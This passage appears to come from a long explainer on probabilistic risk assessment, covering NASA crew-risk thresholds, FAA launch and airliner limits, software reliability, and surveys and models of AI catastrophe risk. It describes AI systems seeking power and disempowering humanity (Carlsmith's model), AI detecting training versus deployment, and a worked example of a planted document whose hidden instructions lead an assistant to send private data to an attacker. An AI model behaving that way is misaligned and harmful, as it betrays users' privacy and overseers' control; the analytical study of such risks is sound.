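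The absolute figures show how much the choice of rocket mattered, which the ranking does not. Adding up the study's estimates for each phase of a Moon mission gives about a 1.6% chance of losing the crew, or 1 in 64. The crew's launch accounts for 3% of that risk. Replacing the chosen rocket with the Delta IV would have raised the total by 0.04 percentage points, a small change compared with the risks of working on the Moon and getting home. The same increase would have mattered much more for trips to the International Space Station, which the study expected to become at least ten times safer than shuttle flights.

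Other decisions in the study also used magnitudes. Analysts estimated the danger from radiation and found that designers could remove more than 1,000 kg of shielding from the capsule, which helped make the preferred mission light enough to fly. A ranking with radiation near the bottom would not have shown how much shielding they could safely remove.

The odds in the table describe a mature rocket. NASA assumed that early flights would be much riskier. It gave a shuttle engine only a 70% chance of starting correctly in flight on its first attempt, because nobody had started one in the air before, and expected the engine to reach its long-term reliability within five flights. For a new methane engine on the spacecraft, it assumed 80% at first and 19 flights to reach long-term reliability. These assumptions greatly raised the estimated risk of the early flights, but they were forecasts of how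 quickly reliability would improve, with little direct evidence behind them.

### Limits for crewed missions

A rocket that ranks fourth may still be safe enough. ULA, which builds the Atlas V and built the Delta IV, argued that both could exceed NASA's crew safety requirements with a robust escape system. That argument depends on a limit, so it requires an absolute figure.

NASA uses two absolute risk figures, a threshold and a goal, for each type of crewed mission. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, explain that the threshold is the highest risk to the crew that the agency will tolerate when a system starts flying, and the goal is the lower risk that the system should reach in the long run. Managers use the threshold when deciding whether to acquire a system. If the system has not yet met the goal, they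 must maintain a safety improvement programme until it does.

NASA requires a system to meet the limit and also to be as safe as reasonably practicable, which means that any further gain in safety would require a disproportionate sacrifice of money, time or performance. For example, even if a capsule easily meets the limit, NASA should still fit a cheap valve that would halve one of its remaining risks. This second requirement depends on comparing the system with the available alternatives, so a PRA can support it by estimating differences in risk, even if the total is doubtful.

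The threshold is harder to apply. Dezfuli and colleagues say that NASA expects it to cover a system's actual risk, including accidents that analysts have missed or underestimated, but the agency's policy gives no method for accounting for these. Dezfuli and colleagues propose a margin for such accidents, like the one behind the multipliers of Benjamin and colleagues. With a threshold of 1 in 270 and a multiplier of two, the PRA's total should not exceed 1 in 540.

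The 1 in 270 figure comes from NASA's programme to buy crew flights to the space station from SpaceX and Boeing. Aviation Week's *NASA Aiming for Safer Space Taxis With Analytical Risk Assessment* reported that this was the limit on the chance of losing a crew during a 210-day mission, with a separate limit of 1 in 500 for launch and reentry. Subtracting the launch and reentry limit leaves about 1 in 590 for the months in orbit, where debris and tiny meteoroids can puncture a docked capsule. NASA's safety advisers doubted that either company would meet the limits.

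NASA had to judge compliance by PRA, because it would take about 800 flights without a loss to show, at 95% confidence, that the risk was below 1 in 270. In judging compliance, the agency also counted precautions such as inspecting capsules for damage in orbit. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which had audited the Davis-Besse decision under its former name, found that NASA had no consistent approach to assessing the risk, so different officials could reach different verdicts on the same spacecraft. Shortly before SpaceX first carried astronauts in May 2020, NASA put the risk at 1 in 276.

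That result met the threshold by 2%. If the threshold covers actual risk, as Dezfuli and colleagues say, then almost any allowance for unmodelled accidents would have pushed the capsule's estimated risk above it. NASA could still reasonably have chosen to fly, because SpaceX had years of experience with a cargo version and the estimate was much better than the roughly 1 in 90 for the last shuttle flights. The decision must have rested on that wider evidence, since a 2% margin in a PRA carries almost no information.

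An overall risk estimate can be of little help once a particular fault appears. In June 2024, several thrusters on Boeing's Starliner capsule failed as it approached the International Space Station with its first crew. NASA's engineers could not be confident how the thrusters would perform during the return, so the agency brought the capsule back empty.

### Artemis

NASA accepts much more risk in Artemis, its current Moon programme. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* covered a March 2026 audit that gives the loss-of-crew thresholds for the first two landings as 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. The whole-mission threshold is nine times the limit for a trip to the station. If both missions carried exactly a 1 in 30 risk, the chance of losing at least one crew would be 6.6%.

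These figures are limits, not estimates, and the lander's risk is difficult to estimate because so much of it is new. SpaceX's version is 171 feet tall and needs an estimated 10 to 20 tanker flights to refuel it in orbit, which nobody has attempted on that scale. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA IG Applauds NASA Contracting for Artemis HLS* (2026), the auditors objected that the uncrewed test landings would not include life support or the elevator that takes the crew down to the surface. They also found the analyses of crew survival in an accident insufficient. A PRA can assign a probability to a stuck elevator, but a test flight could also reveal a fault that the analysts had not listed.

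In February 2026, NASA added a test flight in Earth orbit to its plans for 2027, before a first landing planned for 2028. The test flight should improve safety whatever the true risk is, but it cannot show that the landing will meet the 1 in 30 threshold.

Before Artemis II, which was to carry four astronauts around the Moon, Scientific American quoted NASA manager John Honeycutt as saying that new rockets have historically succeeded about half the time, but that Artemis II was in "a much better position than that". GAO's *NASA* (2026) records that the mission succeeded. One success is weak evidence that the odds were better than the historical rate, since the mission would have had about an even chance of succeeding at that rate too.

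### People under the flight path

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and, under Part 450 of its regulations, limits the expected number of casualties on the ground to 1 in 10,000 per launch, where a casualty is a death or a serious injury. The risk to any one person must not exceed one in a million. Slightly looser limits apply to workers at neighbouring launch sites. The rules do not limit the risk to people on board, because Congress has largely barred the FAA from regulating their safety until 2028.

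Suppose a new rocket has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and 5% of failures would scatter debris over land with ten people per square kilometre. If the debris endangers anyone within a total area of 1,000 square metres, or 0.001 square kilometres, the expected number of casualties is

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.001 × 10 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

The launch's calculated risk is half the limit. If the true chance of failure is 1 in 3, the risk is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the limit, and the vehicle should not fly on that route.

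This absolute figure is more dependable than a loss-of-crew probability. A rocket can fail at most once per launch, so an error in its estimated reliability can raise the figure by at most a factor of ten here, and the population data come from a census. The operator can also reduce the risk without improving the rocket, by flying over the sea. For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, the FAA does not accept a reliability estimate based only on the designers' own analysis. The estimate must also account for how similar new vehicles have performed, so it reflects the poor record of first launches.

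Until 2016 the FAA applied a limit of 30 in a million separately to debris, toxic gas and blast. It then adopted one combined limit and expressed it to a single significant figure because the calculations were uncertain. In 1991 the nuclear regulator's advisers had objected to three-digit core damage frequencies for much the same reason.

### One in a billion

Airliner makers work to the most demanding failure probability in common use. Section 1309 of the FAA's Part 25, which the agency revised in 2024, requires that any catastrophic system failure be "extremely improbable". The rule gives no number, but the FAA's guidance interprets the phrase as about one in a billion per flight hour or less, and allows higher probabilities for less severe failures.

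| Effect of the failure | Term in the rule | Probability per flight hour in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: normally the loss of the aircraft, with many deaths | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ or less |
| Hazardous: for example, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Major: for example, a significant increase in the crew's workload | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ or less |

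The one-in-a-billion figure is based on accident records. Historically, serious accidents from all causes happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators did not want new designs to do worse, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for serious accidents caused by all system failures combined. They then assumed that an airliner had about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each. The guidance describes the number of conditions as an arbitrary assumption.

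Suppose airlines fly 1,000 aircraft of one type for 3,000 hours a year over 30 years, or 90 million hours. A single failure condition at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. If a hundred conditions were all at the limit, the fleet would have nine catastrophes on average. The standard therefore keeps catastrophes rare only if most conditions are much less likely than it allows, or if there are far fewer than a hundred.

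Airliners fly enough hours to test the combined figure. Jet airliners fly roughly 60 million hours a year, so system failures at the limit would cause about six serious accidents a year. Recently there have been only a handful of fatal accidents a year from all causes, which suggests that the systems as a group are within the limit. Airlines also record enough ordinary faults, such as engine shutdowns, for designers to correct the failure rates they use. A new spacecraft may fly a few times a year and change between flights, so its designers get neither check.

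Even in aviation, this evidence comes after certification, and it tests the failure conditions as a group rather than individually. The Boeing 737 MAX, for example, had software that could push the nose down when one sensor gave a false reading. Boeing's analysts rated unwanted activation as less than catastrophic because they expected pilots to respond quickly. That rating allowed a less strict probability limit and exempted the condition from the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Unwanted activation contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. A more accurate sensor failure rate would not have prevented the mistake, because Boeing had applied the wrong limit.

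After the first crash, the FAA calculated that without a fix the design might cause about 15 more fatal accidents over the fleet's life. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. As at the Davis-Besse reactor, the absolute figure was uncertain but supported the safer decision.

### What testing cannot show

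Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish that flight-control software meets the one-in-a-billion standard. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ an hour with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand. Correcting the software after a failure creates a new program, so strictly speaking the engineer must restart the test.

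Common-cause failures limit the benefit of redundancy here too. For example, two teams that write separate programs can misread the same requirement. If two separate computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, a testable rate, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰ if the failures are independent, but about 10⁻⁷ if one failure in a hundred disables both. Butler and Finelli pointed out that demonstrating sufficient independence would take as much testing as demonstrating the original figure.

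The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London put the problem in Bayesian terms. Suppose an engineer starts with no idea of a program's failure rate λ, treating all values as equally likely, and then sees it run for T hours without failing. The updated distribution for λ is Te^(−λT), and the probability that the program survives another t hours is

T / (T + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a one-half chance of surviving the next 1,000. To be 99% sure that it will survive 1,000 hours, an engineer would need to have seen it run for 99,000 hours without failure. Anyone who claims a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour after a few thousand hours of tests must therefore base most of that confidence on other evidence, such as the quality of the design process. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could support so strong a claim.

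John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, later offered a partial answer. Careful development might justify perhaps 90% confidence that a program has no fault capable of causing a catastrophe. Without such a fault, the program would never fail catastrophically, so its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is at least 90%, however long it operates. Early service on a small fleet can then add confidence before the fleet grows. Engineers therefore have to justify a moderate probability that the program is free of dangerous faults, instead of a tiny failure rate. The 90% is still a judgement, but experience with similar programs can inform it.

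Defenders of the standard also value it for the design work it requires. One part cannot reach 10⁻⁹, so designers have to provide backups, separate their power and wiring, and search for anything that could disable them together. That work makes the aircraft safer even if the true rate is 10⁻⁸. The safety record of airliners supports this argument, although the record alone is not enough to separate the target's effect from that of pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation. The argument supports setting the target, but gives no reason to believe a manufacturer who reports having achieved exactly 10⁻⁹.

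Regulators in practice accept part of the objection and do not ask manufacturers to calculate a failure probability for software. Instead, they require developers to complete more checks when an error could have more serious effects, with the most demanding set for programs whose failure could be catastrophic.

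## Surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe

Engineers build up the total risk of a reactor or a spacecraft from smaller parts, but most people who estimate the risk of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) state the total directly, as an opinion. AI researchers call this number a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from less than 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), both from computer scientists.

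### What the number refers to

Part of that range comes from disagreement about AI, and part from people answering different questions. "Doom" can mean human extinction, the permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future, or any civilization-scale disaster. The first two statements in the table come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), and the other three come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

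| Speaker | Probability | Outcome | Time span and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None given |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None given |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Extinction | Within a decade |
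| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction | None given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

These figures do not show who is most pessimistic, because they cover different outcomes, periods and conditions. Amodei's outcome includes disasters that humanity might survive. Hubinger's 10% covers only ten years, and if the risk stayed at that level, it would add up to about 54% by 2100. Williams's 70% assumes that governments and companies do nothing. If the chance of that is 20%, this scenario adds 14 percentage points to the total risk.

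### Who gives which number

Surveys remove some of this confusion by asking many people the same question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the largest such survey of its time in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted about 20,000 AI researchers in 2023, and 2,778 responded. In their most general question, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their organization, AI Impacts, repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as coming soon in October 2025.

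Two studies from 2026 reused that question. The organizers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a version of it (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Kauk (2026) put it word for word to 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. In February 2026, the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* asked attendees of a summit on existential risk a similar question, and 59 agreed to share their answers.

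In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute used a more elaborate method, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people debated their forecasts for months. About half were specialists and the rest were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The XPT figures below come from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

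The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel, which had 339 experts when the institute published *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In May and June 2026 it asked the panel about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

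| Group | Outcome | Median | Spread or mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 5% | Middle 90% of answers from 0% to 70%; mean 16% |
| Harvard audience, 2026 | Nearly the same | Between 40% and 60% | Mean 50.5% |
| Language models, 2026 | The same | 10% | Middle 90% from 3.5% to 15.8% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 25% | Mean 34% |
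| XPT's AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Middle half from 0.25% to 12% |
| XPT's superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Upper quartile 1% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% | – |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% | – |

The XPT's forecasters disagreed much more than the medians show. Across all of them, the 5th percentile for extinction was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, a ratio of nearly 400,000. In the nuclear studies of the 1980s, the corresponding ratio was usually ten or more. Nuclear regulators have never had to work with estimates as far apart as the XPT's, although the XPT ratio measures the spread between people and the nuclear ratio measures the spread within a single analysis.

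Survey results depend heavily on who answers. People who attend an event on AI risk are probably more worried about it than most, which helps explain why the Harvard audience's median was about ten times the researchers'. The organizers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, so experts may disagree partly because they have read different things.

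The language models' estimates agreed most closely, but this is weak evidence that 10% is right. Kauk warns that the estimates are not independent and probably repeat published surveys. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations. Two PRA teams can similarly agree because they use the same failure database.

### The effect of wording

Grace and colleagues asked a random group of researchers a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. Any such outcome is also covered by the general question, so it cannot be more probable. Yet the median answer was 10% in both 2022 and 2023, twice the median for the general question. A third group answered the general question with a 100-year limit, and their median was 5%, the same as without the limit. Either the researchers expected nearly all the risk to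 fall within a century, or they paid little attention to the time span.

Changing the answer format had a far larger effect in a study by Karger and colleagues (2023), who ran the XPT. They gave some college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". These graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those of graduates who answered in the usual way.

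AI Impacts replied that only one study had found this effect, and that someone who meant 0.0001% would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the others. These points reasonably support the view that the researchers meant 5%, but they do not show that 5% is accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute at first misdescribed a result of its own survey, reporting that its experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The 23% was their forecast of the share of the panel that would say, in 2030, that the rapid scenario fitted best. *Introducing LEAP* now has the corrected wording. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate could still have answered 23%, if they expected some colleagues to judge it differently.

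### A total with no sequences behind it

A reviewer of a PRA can rank the contributors to the total risk, replace a wrong operator error rate and recalculate the total, or notice that the list of accident sequences omits floods. A reviewer cannot do any of this with a p(doom) of 10%. If researchers found a reliable way to detect deception by AI systems, someone with that estimate might lower it to 8% or to 2%, but the original number does not determine which.

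The XPT's participants explained their forecasts at length, but Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants had speculated about how a disaster might unfold rather than using quantitative models. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the probability of catastrophe into four factors, but notes that nobody has collected expert estimates of them. Other researchers have started building estimates from scenarios, which makes their assumptions easier to challenge.

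Data on the harm AI has done so far would not be enough to estimate the risk of catastrophe. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and that any such trend would describe current systems, while people worry mostly about future ones. Nuclear analysts have more relevant data, because the pumps and valves in their records resemble those in the plant they are assessing.

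### Whether the rankings are steadier

The surveys could still help people decide which risks to tackle first if their relative results were more reliable than their absolute probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) tested this most directly. In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. Catastrophes included events causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts considered one future in which governments and companies carry on as they are, and another in which they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

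| Risk | Mean severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

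The five risks with the highest severity scores are almost tied, and their order changes with the measure. Competition ties for first by severity but ranks fourth of the five by the chance of catastrophe. With practical efforts to reduce the risk, its chance of catastrophe falls to 7%, below the 12% for environmental harm, which is not in the top five by severity. Overreliance on AI ranks 8th when experts name the three risks that worry them most, but 20th by severity.

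The ranking is also less reliable than it would be if every expert had rated every risk. Each expert rated the severity of only the risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. If specialists in cyberattacks are more pessimistic than specialists in misinformation, the ranking partly reflects who rated each risk. Errors distort a ranking less when they affect all the items similarly, but many of the errors here came from separate groups of raters.

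The experts' probabilities also can't be added to get a total, unlike the frequencies of accident sequences. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be above 90% if all 24 risks were independent, but about 21.5% if they overlapped completely. The risks do overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues caution that nobody estimated the combined probability.

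AI's share of all catastrophic risk is more likely to be a stable relative result, because the same person estimates both the share and the total. In March 2026 the average forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was a 5% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about 3 percentage points from AI. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord gave a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, with 10 points from AI. Ord's total is more than three times as high, but AI's share is 60% in both. The 2026 expert panel put the share at 67% if AI progresses rapidly and about 30% if it progresses slowly. The share varied by a factor of about two between these scenarios, while the probability itself varied by a factor of five.

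The ranking of risks can depend on how bad the outcome has to be. In the XPT forecasts that Hadshar presents, superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing 10% of humanity by 2100, and AI about 2%. For extinction, they ranked AI higher, at 0.38% compared with 0.07% for nuclear weapons.

The order of the groups also changes with the severity of the disaster. The XPT's AI experts gave extinction by AI a probability eight times as high as the superforecasters did. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a much smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters gave it 70%, the experts 62% and the public 35%. The superforecasters expect serious accidents but doubt that these will grow into extinction.

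### Forecasts that events have tested

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but some of the same people's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the XPT's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of AI ability, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and the experts 8.6%.

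Someone who had considered the experts and superforecasters equally credible about AI progress should give the experts 79% of the weight after the Olympiad result. That result is much weaker evidence about danger, because people can agree on how fast AI improves but disagree about whether humans will keep control of it. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, which weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that anyone using these estimates should prefer the superforecasters'.

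Most individuals also did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. But forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on the risks by 2100, so these records cannot show whether 3% or 0.38% is more accurate.

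Experts on the 2026 panel thought a catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely if AI progress was rapid, because society would have less time to adapt. Forecasters who share that view but underestimated AI progress therefore have a reason to raise their estimates of the risk, though the scores do not show by how much.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of extinction by AI should play no part in public policy. They say a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify itself to those who disagree, and they see only three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count similar past events, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, which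 governments could trust only if the forecaster had a good record on similar questions.

They add that no one could tell from a forecaster's record whether that person exaggerates very small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, chance variation in their scores on ordinary questions hides the difference, and a judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to identify the better one by a common scoring rule. If both forecast the same events, their scores on ordinary questions cancel out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, which is still impossible in practice.

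Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to study it or make forecasts about it. AI Impacts has some evidence against this for its own survey. Its invitation did not mention risk, and the researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate, 5%, as the whole group. But 85% of those invited did not take part, so their views are unknown.

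AI Impacts defends the numbers by arguing that policymakers cannot avoid guessing. A government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already guessing how much good and harm it will do, and the guesses of many informed people may be better than the government's own unstated guesses. Hickman, a Metaculus employee, adds in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that explicit probabilities let people see over time whose forecasts about AI are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor agree for milestones such as test results or economic effects, which forecasters can predict repeatedly and check.

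How accurate a government's risk estimate needs to be depends on the decision. If a government values a life at $10 million, a $10 billion research programme that would remove a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe killing 800 million people is worth its cost when that risk is above about 1 in 80,000. Every median in the table of surveys is at least 300 times higher than that, so the programme would still be worthwhile if the medians were a hundred times too high. If restricting AI development would cost $10 trillion and halve the risk, the risk would have to be above 0.25% to justify it. The panel's figure of 2% for slow progress meets that threshold, but nobody can rule out that the figure is ten times too high, in which case the restriction would not be justified.

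Narayanan and Kapoor most want to prevent restrictions on AI development, and their objection is strong for decisions with such large downsides. They also claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that people who cannot estimate the risk also cannot be confident about what would raise it.

Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a measure would change the risk, and a p(doom) gives only the total risk. The "tenth" and the "half" in the two examples are guesses as well. It is also often unclear what a forecaster assumes about safety work. A forecaster might say 2% because AI is not very dangerous, or because companies and governments will work hard to control it. In the second case, a government that relaxed because of the 2% would make the forecast wrong.

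## Scenario models and thresholds for AI risk

Some researchers estimate AI risk by breaking it into steps, as engineers do for a reactor, rather than judging the total directly.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), in which Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems would seek power in ways nobody intended and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability in the table is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The last column gives the factor by which the overall probability would rise if that step were certain.

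| Step | Probability | Running product | Rise if certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% | 65% | 1.5 |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% | 1.25 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive versions that would seek power | 40% | 21% | 2.5 |
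| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 1.5 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 2.5 |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 1.05 |

According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the argument, Carlsmith wrote the report in 2021 and raised the estimate to more than 10% a year later. Faster AI progress alone could not produce that increase in this model, because making the first step certain would raise the total to only 7.9%.

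In PRA terms, this is a single accident sequence. A catastrophe that follows another route, such as a terrorist's use of AI to make a weapon, is not counted in the 5%. Two reviewers also objected that such a chain pushes readers towards low estimates, because a catastrophe seems to need six things to go wrong. One could instead list what has to go right for a safe future. If there are four such things, each with a 90% chance given the ones before it, the risk of failure is 34%.

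Open Philanthropy asked philosophers, AI researchers, and others to review the argument. Their overall probability estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, a factor of almost four million.

The two extreme reviewers cannot have agreed even on which step mattered most. A total above 77% requires a probability above 77% for every step, so making any one step certain would raise the total by a factor of 1.3 at most. A total of 0.00002% requires a probability below 8% for at least one of the six steps, and making that step certain would raise the total at least 13-fold. Only the less worried reviewer saw any step as likely to prevent a catastrophe. Reviewers with totals in between could have agreed on a ranking, but not by using Fussell-Vesely importance, which measures how much of the risk would vanish if an event never happened and equals 1 for every step in a single chain.

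A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* defended comparing risks. Some people are more optimistic than others, which makes their absolute estimates hard to compare, but a person's optimism should affect all of their estimates and so distort the relative sizes less. This is the engineers' argument about shared errors, and it has the same weakness. Someone who lowers the probability of each of Carlsmith's six steps by a fifth gets 1.3% instead of 5.1%, but the same change lowers a two-step risk only from 5% to 3.2%. Optimism therefore makes risks with many steps look smaller relative to risks with few.

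Breaking the total probability into premises makes it easier to check. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matched Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, for example that some AI systems will detect whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can test such a claim on existing systems, but they cannot test a 5% chance of catastrophe that way.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

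A full PRA covers many sequences. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this with a single AI system. Nobody can divide a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates, as engineers divide a cooling system into pumps and valves, so the method breaks down the routes from the system to the harm instead.

The assessors start with a list of hazards in four categories:

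- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, meaning the connections and permissions that let the system act, such as internet access
- impact domains, the parts of society or nature that could suffer

Assessors ask, for each item on the list, what harm would become possible if that item alone reached its highest plausible level. They consider harm from the AI system doing a task well, such as planning a cyberattack, and from doing it badly, such as mismanaging a power station. The list is deliberately incomplete at its most detailed level, where assessors must add hazards specific to the system.

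They then trace each hazard along a pathway with six parts. Suppose an AI assistant can add outside documents to its store of information (the source). An attacker could plant a document containing hidden instructions (the first hazard). The assistant stores the document (an intermediate step) and retrieves it to answer a later question (the way the problem spreads). The assistant then sends private data to the attacker (the final hazard), and the people concerned lose their privacy (the harm).

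The assessors choose among likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten, instead of giving exact probabilities. They also choose one of six severity levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths and have equivalents for other kinds of harm.

Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will try to use a system to attack a power grid within a year. In tests, 30% of attempts got past the system's safeguards, and the team gives an assisted attack a 1% chance of killing 40,000 people. Multiplying these gives a probability of 3 in 10,000, which falls in the band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A standard table combines this band with the severity level to give a risk level of 5 on a scale from 0 to 9. The team's estimate could be three times too high or too low and the band would still be correct, and an error of one band would change the risk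 level by one.

The method ends with a report card that gives the highest risk level in each part of the hazard list and the highest overall, whereas a nuclear PRA adds up the risks from its scenarios. Suppose a system has ten unrelated scenarios that could each kill 500 million people, each with a likelihood between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Each has a risk level of 7, so the report card shows a 7. The chance that at least one happens is about ten times higher, which would make the level 8. A separate table counts the scenarios in each band, so a careful reader could notice that the combined risk is higher.

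Using the maximum also makes comparisons between systems less fair. A team that examines more scenarios is more likely to find one with a high level, and under the method, teams keep the highest well-justified estimate when members disagree. A thorough assessment could therefore make a system look more dangerous than a similar one assessed quickly. The same level can also represent very different amounts of harm. At the lower edges of the bands, a risk level of 7 can mean 70 expected deaths or 5,000.

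Wisakanto and colleagues want absolute estimates that can guide decisions throughout a system's life, including whether to add safeguards or stop using it. They admit the estimates will be imprecise and another team may not reproduce them exactly. Their workbook was still in early user testing, and they left studies of consistency between teams to future work. Nuclear engineers learned how much their risk estimates depended on the team only when several teams analysed the same plant.

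### Ransomware with and without AI

Misuse of AI by criminals is easier to quantify because the crimes already happen. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack for SaferAI, a non-profit. They followed a procedure from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

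Murray and colleagues' most detailed published example involves gangs of about ten people that attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. A gang gets in through a flaw in internet-connected software, steals data, encrypts the company's files and demands a ransom. They first estimated the yearly damage if AI gave the criminals no real help.

| Quantity | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
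|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
| Average ransom per successful attack, counting refusals to pay as zero | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
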